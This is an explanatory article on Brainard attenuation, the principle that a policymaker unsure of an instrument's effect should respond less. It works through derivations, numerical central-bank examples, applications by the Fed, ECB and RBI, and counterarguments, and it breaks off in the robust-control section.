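# Brainard attenuation: acting more cautiously when the effects of policy are uncertain

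## What did Brainard show about acting when the effects of policy are uncertain?

Brainard attenuation is the principle that an economic policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should usually do less with it than one who knows. It is named after the American economist William Brainard. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) showed that this kind of uncertainty changes which policy is best.

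### The policymaker's problem

A policymaker adjusts an *instrument*, such as an interest rate or the strictness of a rule, to bring a *target*, such as inflation, to a chosen value. The *gap* is the distance between that value and the one the policymaker expects if policy does not change. The *multiplier* is how much the target moves per unit change in the instrument.

A hypothetical central bank wants 2% inflation but expects 0% under its present policy. Its economists think each percentage point cut from the interest rate will add half a point to inflation, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. These invented numbers are enough to illustrate Brainard's model.

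The bank can miss its target because oil prices jump or a harvest fails. Such disturbances move inflation whatever the bank does with its rate, and economists call uncertainty about them *additive uncertainty*. The bank can also miss because the half-point figure is wrong. With this *multiplier uncertainty*, the error depends on how far the bank moves its rate, so a four-point cut puts four times as much error into inflation as a one-point cut.

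Brainard measured the harm from missing a target by the square of the miss, a *quadratic loss*. Overshooting by one point is then as bad as undershooting by one, and a miss of two points is four times as bad as a miss of one. More variable misses therefore raise the average loss even when the average size of the miss is unchanged. A central bank that misses by 2 points every year has an average loss of 4, while one that alternates between misses of 1 and 3 points has an average loss of 5.

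### Certainty equivalence

The standard advice before Brainard came from Herbert Simon and Henri Theil. They showed in the 1950s that a policymaker should ignore uncertainty and act as if the best estimates were true when the model is linear, the loss is quadratic and the uncertainty is purely additive. The conference paper *Certainty equivalence and model uncertainty* describes the procedure as two steps: find the best policy under perfect foresight, then replace the unknown future values with forecasts.

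In the example, the *certainty-equivalent response* is the gap divided by the multiplier, 2/0.5 = 4. The bank cuts its rate by four points and expects to hit its target exactly. Disturbances will still make it miss, but the interest rate doesn't affect their size, so the bank has no reason to choose a different rate. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, calls these disturbances a deadweight loss that does not change the policymaker's incentives.

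That theorem is convenient, but it requires policymakers to know a lot. As the Bank of England economists Nicoletta Batini, Ben Martin and Chris Salmon explain in *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999), it holds when policymakers know the numerical values linking one economic variable to another, the current state of the economy and the form of the relationships between variables. Brainard dropped the assumption that they know the numerical values.

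### The derivation

Brainard's policymaker does not know the multiplier but does know the odds: it has a mean and a variance for the multiplier, and takes both as given. Write the target as

y = Px + u

where x is the setting of the instrument, P is the uncertain multiplier and u stands for everything else that moves the target. P has mean p and variance s². The gap g is the desired value of y minus the expected value of u.

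The average of a squared miss always equals the square of the average miss plus the variance. The average miss is px − g. The variance of Px is s²x², because multiplying a random quantity by x multiplies its variance by x². If P and u are independent, the two variances simply add:

expected loss = (px − g)² + s²x² + var(u)

The last term does not contain x, which is the Simon and Theil result again. The middle term does, and it makes all the difference. To find the lowest point, set the slope with respect to x to zero:

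2p(px − g) + 2s²x = 0

and solve:

x = pg/(p² + s²) = (g/p) / (1 + (s/p)²)

The right-hand form is the certainty-equivalent response, g/p, divided by a number that exceeds one whenever the multiplier is uncertain. This reduction in the response is called *attenuation*, and its degree depends only on s/p, the standard deviation of the multiplier relative to its mean. In the example, s/p is 0.5, so the divisor is 1.25 and the bank should cut by 3.2 points instead of 4, leaving an expected gap of 0.4. The table below shows what the bank gains in return, omitting the variance of u, which is the same in every row.

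| Response | Expected gap left | Squared expected miss | Variance added by policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A bank can lower its expected loss by deliberately aiming short of its target. Suppose the multiplier is either 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, which gives the mean and standard deviation of the example. A cut of 4 points raises inflation by either 1 or 3 points, which misses the target by one point and produces a loss of 1 in both cases. A cut of 3.2 points raises inflation by either 0.8 or 2.4 points. The miss is then 1.2 points when policy is weak, for a loss of 1.44, and 0.4 points when policy is strong, for a loss of 0.16. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.80. Trimming the cut lowers inflation three times as much when the bank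 overshoots as when it undershoots, because the multiplier is three times as large.

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, attributes the result entirely to this asymmetry between aggressive and timid policy. Larger settings of the instrument make the outcome more volatile, so the policymaker chooses a smaller one and accepts missing the target on average in exchange for a steadier outcome. Uncertainty about u creates no such asymmetry, so it doesn't affect the best setting.

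In this model, the best response is smaller than the full response but not zero, unless the instrument's average effect is zero. At the full response of 4, the expected miss is zero, and because the miss is squared, a small one adds little to the loss. Cutting the response to 3.9 adds 0.0025 to the loss through the expected miss and removes about 0.05 through lower variance. Starting from no response, a small step adds almost no variance and begins to close the gap when it is widest. A policymaker who cites Brainard as a general reason for doing nothing has therefore misread the formula.

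### Weak effects and noisy estimates

The two rules differ most when the instrument seems weak. If the standard deviation stays at 0.25 and the mean multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the certainty-equivalent response rises from 4 to 20, because a weaker instrument has to move further to close the same gap. Brainard's response falls from 3.2 to about 2.8. With this gap and standard deviation, it cannot exceed 4, whatever the mean.

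That matters in practice because policymakers usually get their multipliers from statistical estimates, which can be near zero by chance. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study a policymaker who sees only a normally distributed estimate of a fixed but unknown effect. With one instrument and one target, treating the estimate as true gives an infinite expected loss for any true effect other than zero, however precise the estimate. This happens because estimates near zero prompt enormous responses, and they occur often enough to make the average loss infinite. Brainard's formula keeps the expected loss finite. It also beats doing nothing in this one-target case, as the statistician Mark Berliner proved in 1983.

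The infinity arises partly because the normal distribution allows estimates arbitrarily close to zero. A policymaker who could rule out tiny effects in advance would not face it. But a comparison of how often each approach does harm also favors Brainard's formula. When the true effect is as large as the standard error of the estimate, Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate that a policymaker who takes the estimate at face value ends up worse off than if they had done nothing 30.9% of the time. With Brainard's formula, this happens about 16% of the time, and only when the estimate has the wrong sign.

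Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, reach a similar conclusion for policymakers who choose a path of interest rates over several quarters. They argue that, in a large-sample approximation, a rule that shrinks the response always has a lower expected loss than one that treats the estimates as true.

### A smaller response and a slower one

Brainard's formula concerns how much to do in a single period. People often confuse attenuation with *gradualism*, which means spreading a response over several steps. Martin shows how attenuation can produce gradualism when the policymaker acts repeatedly.

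Suppose that the gap persists until policy closes it, that each cut shifts inflation once and for all, and that the bank reapplies the formula each period. It cuts by 3.2 points and expects a remaining gap of 0.4. It then cuts by another 0.64, then by 0.128, and so on. The cuts add up to 4, the certainty-equivalent total, so the bank acts more slowly but does just as much in the end. If part of the gap would have faded by itself, the total is smaller, because some of the gap disappears before the bank responds to it. Whether a Brainard policymaker does less overall therefore depends on how long the problem lasts, which the one-period formula leaves out.

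### When the multiplier and the disturbances move together

The derivation assumed that P and u are independent. Without that assumption the variance of the target gains a further term, 2x·cov(P,u), and the best response becomes

x = (pg − cov(P,u)) / (p² + s²)

A negative covariance raises the response. If interest-rate cuts work best in years when inflation would otherwise come in below forecast, a cut acts as a partial hedge because it raises inflation most when the bank most needs it to. With a covariance of −0.4, the bank in the example should cut by 1.4/0.3125 = 4.48 points, more than if it knew the multiplier for certain.

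If u has a standard deviation of 2, this covariance corresponds to a correlation of −0.8. The expected loss, including the variance of u, is 1.73 at a cut of 4.48, slightly less than the 1.80 at the certainty-equivalent cut of 4. A policymaker who attenuates out of habit and cuts by only 3.2 does worst, with an expected loss of 2.24.

A negative covariance alone doesn't overturn the principle. In the example, the best response exceeds 4 points only when the covariance is below −0.25. Between −0.25 and zero, the bank should still hold back, but by less than the simple formula implies. A positive covariance calls for extra caution, and at +0.4 the best cut drops to 1.92 points. Above +1, the bank should raise its rate even though it expects inflation to be too low, because the added risk from cutting would outweigh the whole benefit of closing the gap.

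The Bank of England economists point out that Brainard himself noted cases in which conservatism fails because the parameters vary together. Shupp's *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (1976) found that other writers followed Brainard in attributing any increase in the vigour of policy to covariation. The slogan that uncertainty means caution is therefore not quite Brainard's theorem, which includes a covariance whose sign the theory does not fix.

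### Several instruments for one target

Brainard's other result concerns how many instruments to use. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had taught that policymakers need as many independent instruments as they have targets, and that any more are superfluous. This is true if the multipliers are certain, because one interest rate can then close one gap without the help of a second instrument.

When multipliers are uncertain, the counting rule of one instrument per target no longer holds. In Brainard's words, "in general all instruments are used, even if there is only one target variable." A policymaker uses several instruments for the same reason that an investor spreads money over several risky shares. The expected movement of the target corresponds to the expected return, and the variance that each instrument adds corresponds to the risk. When the errors in the instruments' effects are independent,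 some of them cancel.

Give the central bank a second instrument, say the purchase of government bonds, with the same mean effect of 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 0.25, independent of the first. The expected loss, again leaving out the variance of u, is

(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2)² + 0.0625x₁² + 0.0625x₂²

and it is lowest when the bank sets both instruments at about 1.78. The loss falls from 0.80 to about 0.44. The bank uses each instrument far less than it would use either one alone, yet it does more in total (3.56 units against 3.2) and leaves a smaller expected gap (0.22 against 0.4). Diversifying reduces the need for caution. Ten such instruments would bring the loss down to about 0.10 and close almost the whole gap.

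A second instrument helps even if its effect is less certain than the first's. If it has the same mean effect but twice the standard deviation, the bank should use it a quarter as much as the first (0.67 compared with 2.67), and the loss still falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If the instruments' errors are independent, the bank should use each in proportion to its mean effect divided by its variance, so it should make some use of even a poor instrument. An instrument with no average effect on the target can also be worth using if its errors offset those of another.

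How much it helps to split the response between the two instruments depends on how independent their errors are. If both work through the same uncertain channel, so that they always turn out strong or weak together, splitting the response doesn't help, and the best total response returns to 3.2 and the loss to 0.80.

Brainard also showed that the usefulness of a policy instrument depends on how predictable its effect is, as well as on the effect's expected size. A change in the economy that doubles an instrument's average effect can therefore make it less useful if the effect also becomes less predictable. If the mean effect in the example doubles to 1 while the standard deviation triples to 0.75, the lowest loss the bank can reach with that instrument rises from 0.80 to 1.44.

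### An earlier derivation

Brainard was not the first to reach the formula. Montiel Olea and colleagues credit it, to the best of their knowledge, to a 1962 article by Fisher, and credit Brainard with popularising it among economists for the case of a single target. This is Walter D. Fisher, not the statistician R. A. Fisher. His article had appeared a year earlier as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation, an economics research centre at Yale. Statisticians often credit the rule to Arnold Zellner's work of 1971.

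Fisher (1961), in *Estimation in the Linear Decision Model*, showed that the estimates that lead to the best decision differ from the usual ones, and that a statistician needs some knowledge of the decision-maker's welfare function to produce them. In the running example, the best estimate of the multiplier is 0.5, and anyone who wants to predict the effect of a rate cut should use it. But a bank that divides the gap of 2 by a single number should use 0.625 to get the right answer of 3.2, treating its instrument as a quarter stronger than it believes.

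Fisher had already covered the case of several instruments and several targets, so the principle carries Brainard's name more because his 1967 article was widely read than because he was first. The economist Alan Blinder later gave the version that most central bankers remember, which Martin paraphrases as working out the certainty-equivalent response and then doing less.

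## How do central banks use the principle, and how much caution does it justify?

Blinder took the principle with him to the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), where he was vice chairman in the mid-1990s. A later vice chair, Jefferson (2024), quotes Blinder's view that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate" in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*. This advice doesn't specify how much less a central bank should do, or which doubts should make it cautious.

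Blinder (2006) concedes in *Monetary Policy Today* that "there is no Brainard conservatism theorem," because the result needs the covariances to be small and later research found it fragile in more complex models. He still recommends caution, on the intuition that it is wiser in practice than the mathematics can show.

### Which uncertainty do central bankers cite?

In Brainard's model, only uncertainty about the multiplier justifies attenuation. Central bankers who appeal to caution often have some other uncertainty in mind.

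The best-known image of caution under uncertainty comes from Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), in March 2019. The ECB had just announced new loans to banks and a longer wait before any rate rise (Draghi and de Guindos, 2019, *Press Conference*). When a reporter asked why it hadn't held off until the uncertainty cleared, Draghi answered that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." He was also defending a decision to act, and another reporter had already described the package as "shock and awe." The uncertainty he had described came from trade threats, Brexit and weak emerging markets, and from not knowing how long they would weigh on the euro area. Those disturbances would affect inflation whatever the ECB did, so in Brainard's model they don't justify smaller steps. Draghi could have argued that nervous banks and firms respond less predictably to cheap credit,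 which would be multiplier uncertainty, but he didn't make that argument in his answer.

Jefferson correctly states the principle as a response to doubt about the power of monetary policy, but his main example fits it poorly. In the late 1990s, US unemployment fell so low that many economists expected inflation to rise. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, suspected that faster productivity growth had made lower unemployment safe, and he repeatedly persuaded his colleagues to wait another meeting before raising rates. Inflation fell from above 2% in 1996 to below 2% in 1997 and 1998, while the Fed raised its rate only once. Jefferson credits Brainard's principle, but Greenspan doubted that unemployment was too low. If he expected no rise in inflation, he had reason to leave rates alone even if he was certain about the effects of policy.

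A different result gives Greenspan better support. Suppose a central bank follows a simple rule that responds to inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. If the bank measures the gap badly, it should give it less weight. In a model of the euro area, Gert Peersman and Frank Smets found that measurement error lowered the best weight on output from 1.58 to 1.41 and raised the weight on inflation from 1.53 to 1.65, according to Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. The bank relies more on inflation, which it can measure well, but does not necessarily do less overall.

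Jefferson doesn't treat caution as a general rule. He points out that the Fed began cutting rates in 2007 by half a point, followed with quarter-point cuts, and by the autumn of 2008 had given up on small steps and cut its rate effectively to zero.

Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, cited Brainard's principle twice in the spring of 2026, during an energy shock centred on West Asia, which supplies half of India's imported crude oil. At Princeton in April, in *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, Malhotra (2026) correctly stated the principle that a central bank unsure of its instrument's effect should move it less, but then described this as gradualism, which is a different idea. In Zurich in May, in *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty*, Malhotra (2026) said only that the principle "essentially talks about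 gradualism."

By then the Reserve Bank had chosen to wait and see whether higher energy prices would fade or spread into wages, transport and production costs. That uncertainty is again about the shock. Malhotra's case for "looking through" a temporary price rise is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Brainard's principle. Interest rates affect inflation only after a long delay, so the bank should respond to the gap it expects when a rate change would take effect. If the price rise will be over by then, that gap is zero, and so is the certainty-equivalent response.

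Malhotra did mention some multiplier uncertainty at Princeton. He said that economists don't know exactly how rate changes reach the economy, or the slope of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. But he described these doubts as always present, even in calm times. They would justify making every rate change smaller, but they would justify extra caution in a crisis only if the crisis made policy's effects harder to predict.

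### Doing less and moving slowly

Central banks usually change interest rates in small steps. Blinder's figures, which run to March 2006, show that 79% of the Fed's rate changes since 1987 were a quarter of a percentage point or less. The share was 88% at the Bank of England and 89% at Sweden's Riksbank. Between June 2004 and June 2006, the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point at 17 consecutive meetings.

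Spreading a change over several meetings is gradualism, and it may involve no attenuation. In the running example, a bank that cuts by one point at each of four meetings still makes the full certainty-equivalent cut.

Attenuation does produce gradualism when the bank reapplies Brainard's formula each period to whatever gap remains, as in Martin's account. Write X for the total cut so far and X* for the certainty-equivalent total, g/p. The remaining gap is g − pX, so the next cut is

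p(g − pX) / (p² + s²) = (1 − θ)(X* − X), where θ = s² / (p² + s²)

Each period the bank covers the same fraction, 1 − θ, of the remaining distance to X* (80% in the example, where θ is 0.2). Economists call this *partial adjustment*, and they fit the same kind of equation to interest-rate data. In that equation, the new rate is θ times the old rate plus 1 − θ times the rate the bank ultimately wants.

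Real central banks look much slower. Blinder puts the typical estimate of θ at 0.8 or more in quarterly data, so central banks cover at most a fifth of the distance each quarter. For multiplier uncertainty alone to make a bank this slow, the standard deviation of the multiplier would have to be twice its mean. The bank in the example, with a mean of 0.5, would need a standard deviation of 1. If its beliefs followed a normal distribution, it would put the chance that cutting rates lowers inflation at 31%, and few central bankers can be that unsure about the direction of the effect.

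This simple model also implies too many reversals. It assumes a new multiplier each period, because a bank facing a fixed one would learn about it from the first cut. If each multiplier is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, the first cut of 3.2 points overshoots half the time, and the bank then has to raise its rate. Yet Blinder finds that the Fed under Greenspan changed direction within three months only three times in 98 moves, and the Bank of England once in 32. Delays explain part of the difference, because a bank seldom knows within three months that it has overshot.

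Blinder offers four other explanations for gradualism, any of which he thinks would be enough:

- Central banks hate to reverse course, so they move slowly to keep the option of stopping.
- Economic shocks persist, and forecasts change slowly in response.
- Central banks want to avoid unsettling financial markets.
- When markets expect a series of small moves, long-term interest rates can respond strongly to the first one.

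The economist Glenn Rudebusch favours persistent shocks as the explanation for long series of small rate changes. If the Fed were instead moving slowly towards a rate it had already chosen, traders could forecast much of its path more than three months ahead. Vansteenberghe reports Rudebusch's finding that market interest rates are inconsistent with this. A long series of small changes is therefore weak evidence that a central bank is following Brainard's principle.

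### Estimates from around 2000

A more direct way to measure how much caution Brainard's principle justifies is to calculate the best policy in a model of the economy twice, first treating the model's estimated coefficients as exact and then allowing for their margins of error. Vansteenberghe's survey covers several such exercises, and in most of them allowing for the margins of error made little difference to the best policy.

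Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin (1999) used a small model in which every coefficient was uncertain, with independent errors. The Brainard adjustment reduced the response by 2.5%. In the one-period formula, a multiplier whose standard deviation is about 16% of its mean would give the same reduction. With that reduction, the bank in the running example would cut by 3.9 points instead of 4.

Peersman and Smets (1999) also found that ordinary parameter uncertainty hardly mattered in their euro-area model, though they noted that they had not tried very different models. Rudebusch (2001) studied a simple rule for setting US interest rates and found that uncertainty had a "negligible" effect when it concerned only the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, and a "quite modest" effect overall. He wrote that his analysis assumed policymakers believed in the model he was using, and that the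 result would be undercut if they were working from a completely different one.

Brian Sack (2000) reached the opposite conclusion, that parameter uncertainty explained a considerable part of the Fed's gradualism. His result came from a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a statistical model that predicts each variable from past values of all the variables and takes little from economic theory. He also let the central bank respond to everything in the model, whereas Rudebusch had restricted it to a simple rule.

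Rudebusch attributed Sack's result to his use of a VAR, which has many imprecisely estimated coefficients. A policy tailored to those estimates responds to their random errors, so allowing for uncertainty appears important because the policy it corrects was so erratic. The objection is fair if no central bank would ever follow such a policy. But Brainard's formula is meant to restrain exactly this kind of response to estimation error, so Sack's result also shows how much the formula can matter when economists assume less about the economy.

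### A larger estimate in 2026

Montiel Olea and colleagues took up the question with newer methods and found a good deal more caution than most of the earlier studies. Their starting point is the enormous move that a bank makes when it divides the gap by an estimate near zero. Suppose the true multiplier in the running example is 0.5, but the bank sees only an estimate with a standard error of 0.25:

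| Estimated multiplier | Cut if the bank treats it as exact | Resulting inflation | Cut under Brainard's formula | Resulting inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.3% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 40.0 | 20.0% | 1.5 | 0.8% |

The bank moves most drastically when it has the least evidence that its instrument works. If the errors are normally distributed, about one estimate in 45 falls within 0.05 of zero. Brainard's formula avoids these extreme moves because the variance in its denominator doesn't shrink with the estimate.

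Most central banks care about more than one outcome, and about each of them over several years. With one instrument and several equally important targets, Brainard's response becomes

x = Σeᵢgᵢ / (Σeᵢ² + Σvᵢ)

where eᵢ is the estimated effect on target i, gᵢ is the gap and vᵢ is the variance of the estimate. A bank that treats its estimates as exact leaves out Σvᵢ. With three or more targets its expected loss is no longer infinite, because all the estimates would have to be near zero at once to produce an enormous response. But if the errors are strongly correlated, the estimates tend to go wrong together, and the expected loss can still be as large as one likes, even when the total amount of noise is small.

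Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the formula to US monetary policy. Their policymaker cares equally about inflation and unemployment in each of 20 quarters, which makes 40 targets, and can make a one-off change to the Fed's interest rate. They used forecasts from 90 dates between June 1980 and December 2022, treating each date as a separate decision. They estimated the effects of policy once, from data for 1991 to 2019, so the proportional reduction is the same at every date. Brainard's response was 0.706 times the certainty-equivalent response, a reduction of about 29%. At that ratio, the bank in the running example would cut by 2.8 points instead of 4.

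To test whether this caution reduces losses, they treated a VAR fitted to US data as the true economy and simulated 10,000 samples from it, each as long as the real one. For each sample they re-estimated the effects of policy, worked out both responses at all 90 dates and calculated the losses using the true effects.

The median difference in loss between Brainard's response and the certainty-equivalent response was close to zero, and Brainard's did better only 49.8% of the time. On average, however, Brainard's response reduced the loss by an amount equal to 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing. Montiel Olea and colleagues equate this with avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 percentage points for five years. The gain came from the minority of samples in which the estimated effects were small and the certainty-equivalent response was therefore very large. At the 99th percentile,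 the loss from that response could exceed the loss from Brainard's by several times the loss from doing nothing. The certainty-equivalent response was also more likely than Brainard's, often twice as likely, to leave the economy worse off than doing nothing.

Brainard's rule therefore works like insurance, and a central banker would see no benefit from it in an ordinary year. Central banks may also be able to get some of the benefit without the rule. The simulation put no lower limit on interest rates, and a real committee would presumably refuse to move its rate by 20 points, whatever its economists calculated.

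### Why not do nothing?

Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove a result that seems to justify far more caution than Brainard recommended. A *minimax* policymaker chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the policymaker has more than one target and the policy's effects could be very small, the only minimax choice is to ignore the data and do nothing.

Suppose a bank wants to raise two outcomes by one unit each, but its instrument raises one of them by e and lowers the other by e. If the bank moves the instrument by x, its loss is

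(1 − ex)² + (1 + ex)² = 2 + 2e²x²

Doing nothing gives a loss of 2, and any move increases it. A bank that responds to noisy estimates will sometimes move, so its expected loss in this case is above 2. A bank that never moves has a loss of exactly 2 in every case. With a single target this can't happen, because an instrument is useless only if it has no effect, and then moving it does no harm.

Despite this proof, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend Brainard's rule. Doing nothing protects the bank against an instrument that happens to pull its targets in opposite directions, but it also means ignoring evidence that the instrument works well. Brainard's rule keeps nearly all of that protection. With one instrument, its expected loss is never more than about 10.4% above the do-nothing loss, however many targets there are and however their errors are correlated. That figure comes from a numerical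 search with a million starting points, and they prove a looser limit of 16.9%. As the estimates become more precise, the loss under Brainard's rule approaches the lowest attainable.

The guarantee is weaker with more instruments. For two, the proven upper bound on the excess loss is 86.6%. The true maximum is probably much lower, because the same general formula gives 45.7% for one instrument, more than four times the worst case actually found.

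### Why the newer figure is larger

A reduction of 29% is more than ten times Estrella and Mishkin's 2.5%, most likely because the newer study assumes less about how the economy works. In a small model, a few coefficients determine the effect of a rate change in every later quarter, so the whole sample helps to estimate the whole path. Montiel Olea and colleagues used *local projections*, which estimate the effect in each quarter separately. This avoids errors from a badly specified model but leaves much wider margins of error. Sack's VAR also relied on fewer assumptions than the small models and implied more caution.

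The 40 targets probably add to the difference, because in some quarters a rate change has little effect on inflation or unemployment. Those quarters add uncertainty to the formula but little estimated effect. If the bank in the running example also cared about a second quarter in which its estimated effect was zero, with the same standard error of 0.25, its best response would fall from 80% of the certainty-equivalent response to 67%. Extra targets don't increase caution if policy affects them all equally and the estimates are equally precise.

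The two figures also measure slightly different things, because Estrella and Mishkin adjusted a rule that a central bank applies repeatedly, while Montiel Olea and colleagues adjusted a single move.

The smaller figure is not necessarily the more reliable one. A small model's margins of error show how precisely the data determine its coefficients if the model is right, but they leave out the chance that it is wrong. Brainard's formula likewise allows for noise in an estimate but not for bias. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore advise policymakers who worry about bad outcomes to prefer noisy estimates with little bias to precise ones that may be biased. They show that even with a single target, any possible bias, however small, again makes doing nothing the only minimax choice.

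Their own 29% may be too low for the same reason. It accounts for sampling error in effects estimated with data from 1991 to 2019, but they apply those effects to decisions from 1980 to 2022. If the power of monetary policy changed over that period, a central bank faced more uncertainty than the formula includes.

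## When does uncertainty call for a stronger response instead?

Brainard's formula covers a single decision, in which the policymaker can change only the uncertainty about the effect of its own action. But a central bank acts year after year, and its current actions affect how predictable later inflation will be, what firms expect and how much room it has left to act. Any of these can give it a reason to respond more strongly when it is uncertain.

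### Uncertain persistence

Bursts of inflation can fade within months or last for years. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) showed that a central bank unsure how long inflation will persist may do best to respond more strongly to shocks, while uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens the response.

The model, as Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, sets it out, has one equation for inflation and one for output. Write h for inflation's distance from its target and y for the output gap. Then

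next period's h = a·h + b·y + a shock

where a is the persistence of inflation. The interest rate affects output one period later, and output affects inflation one period after that. If a varies unpredictably with variance v, it adds v·h² to the variance of next period's inflation. The further inflation is from target, the harder it is to predict. In Brainard's problem a larger move adds variance, but here a larger move can remove some, because it leaves a smaller gap for the uncertain persistence to multiply.

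A simplified version of the running example shows the effect. The bank knows that its multiplier is 0.5 and can move only once. Whatever gap it leaves carries over to the next year, multiplied by a persistence that averages 0.5. Moving the rate also pushes output away from its sustainable level, at a cost of 0.25x². The expected loss over the two years is

(1 + 0.5² + v)(2 − 0.5x)² + 0.25x²

With no uncertainty about persistence (v = 0), the best cut is 2.2 points. If persistence has a standard deviation of 0.5 (v = 0.25), the best cut rises to 2.4 points. This effect is modest, and ordinary uncertainty about the multiplier can cancel it. If the multiplier also has its usual standard deviation of 0.25, independent of persistence, the best cut is 2.1 points, slightly less than with no uncertainty about either.

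This result holds only if the bank wants to avoid moving output. Otherwise it would cut by 4 points and close the whole gap, and uncertainty about persistence would give it no reason to cut further. The same condition applies in Söderström's model, where, as Pinkwart points out, a bank that cares only about inflation should make the certainty-equivalent response.

Pinkwart also found that the result depends on how the model specifies the persistence of inflation. Söderström measured inflation as its distance from its long-run average, which equals the target, and assumed that persistence was independent of the shocks to that distance. Inflation is then most predictable when it is on target. If persistence instead multiplies the inflation rate itself, inflation is most predictable at zero, and a bank with a 2% target should set a somewhat higher interest rate even when inflation is on target.

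The advice reverses for the bank in the running example, which expects 0% inflation. Raising inflation to 2% now makes inflation the following year less predictable, so the best cut falls from 2.2 points to 2.0. Under this assumption, uncertain persistence is a reason to respond more strongly only when inflation is high.

### When firms expect caution

Jerome Powell, as chair of the Fed, explained Brainard's principle by saying that a doctor who doesn't know how strong a medicine is should start with a slightly lower dose. Unlike an infection, inflation depends on how firms expect the central bank to respond, because firms that expect higher inflation set higher prices. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) argue in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* that this makes the principle risky for central banks, even though it is wise for policy in general.

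Turn the running example upside down, so that the bank wants 2% inflation but expects 4%. The certainty-equivalent response is to raise the rate by 4 points. Suppose that firms know how the bank behaves and add any inflation they expect above 2% to their own price rises:

1. The bank follows Brainard's formula and plans to raise its rate by 3.2 points, which would leave inflation at 2.4%.
2. Firms foresee the extra 0.4 points and raise their prices by that much more, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.4.
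3. The bank applies the formula to the larger gap and raises its rate by 3.84 points, which leaves inflation at 2.48%.
4. Firms foresee that too, and the process continues until the bank has raised its rate by 4 points and inflation averages 2.5%.

The central bank ends up acting as strongly as if it had ignored the uncertainty, but with inflation further from its target. In *A pitfall of cautiousness*, a shorter account of the research, Dupraz and colleagues describe this as the limiting outcome when the bank makes a one-off decision, as in Brainard's model.

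The expected loss in the example is 1.25. If the bank could convince firms that it would make the full response, they would expect 2% inflation, the same 4-point rise would be enough and the loss would be 1.00. But once firms had set their prices on that basis, the bank could reduce its loss to 0.80 by raising its rate by only 3.2 points. Firms that understand this won't believe the promise. Dupraz and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to discretion, meaning that the bank chooses afresh each time, and conclude that it would often do better to commit in advance to ignoring its doubts about the multiplier.

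How much this matters depends on how strongly firms react. If they pass on only half of the extra inflation they expect, the bank raises its rate by about 3.6 points and its loss is 0.99, so caution still helps, but only barely. The effect also depends on firms recognising the shock. In a dynamic version of the model, people learn about it gradually, and Dupraz and colleagues find that the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually set the rate it would have set without concern about uncertainty. They say that their model is too stylised to estimate how much harm following Brainard's principle does in practice, and that a bank may have other good reasons to move gradually, such as protecting output or financial stability.

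### Running out of room to cut

Central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than deposits that shrink. Economists call this limit the *effective lower bound*. When rates are already close to it, a central bank that does too little now may be unable to make up for it later.

Suppose the bank in the running example starts with a rate of 5% and can't go below zero. Each point cut adds half a point to inflation, lastingly. If the bank leaves a gap open, people come to expect low inflation and the gap grows by half over the next year. A new shock then widens it by another 0.5 points. The bank tries to close whatever gap it faces in the second year:

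| First cut | Gap left | Gap in the second year | Second cut needed | Room left | Final shortfall in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The bank that cuts by one point keeps the most room for later cuts but ends up furthest from its target, because the gap has grown too large for those cuts to close. Expected inflation also falls while the interest rate is stuck, which raises the real cost of borrowing when the bank most wants to lower it.

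The argument holds only if the interest rate is near its floor and the gap grows when the bank leaves it open. Without the floor, all three banks would reach their target in the second year. If half of the remaining gap closed by itself instead of growing, a bank that cut by one point would need only 2.5 points more and would have 4 available. A bank that can also buy bonds can ease policy further than its interest rate alone allows.

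The lower-bound argument supports large rate cuts when inflation is too low, but not large increases when inflation is too high, because rates have no comparable ceiling. The ECB (2025) accordingly mentions the lower bound only when discussing shocks that push inflation down.

### Guarding against the wrong model

All of these arguments use ordinary probabilities. A policymaker who doesn't understand the economy well enough to know which model is right may be unable to supply them. *Robust control*, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from engineering, replaces the probabilities over models with an imagined opponent. The policymaker starts from a benchmark model and chooses a policy. The opponent then distorts the model to make that policy perform as badly as possible, but pays a penalty that grows with the distortion. The policymaker chooses the policy that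 holds up best:

min over x, max over m, of { E_m[L(x)] − κ·D(m, m₀) }

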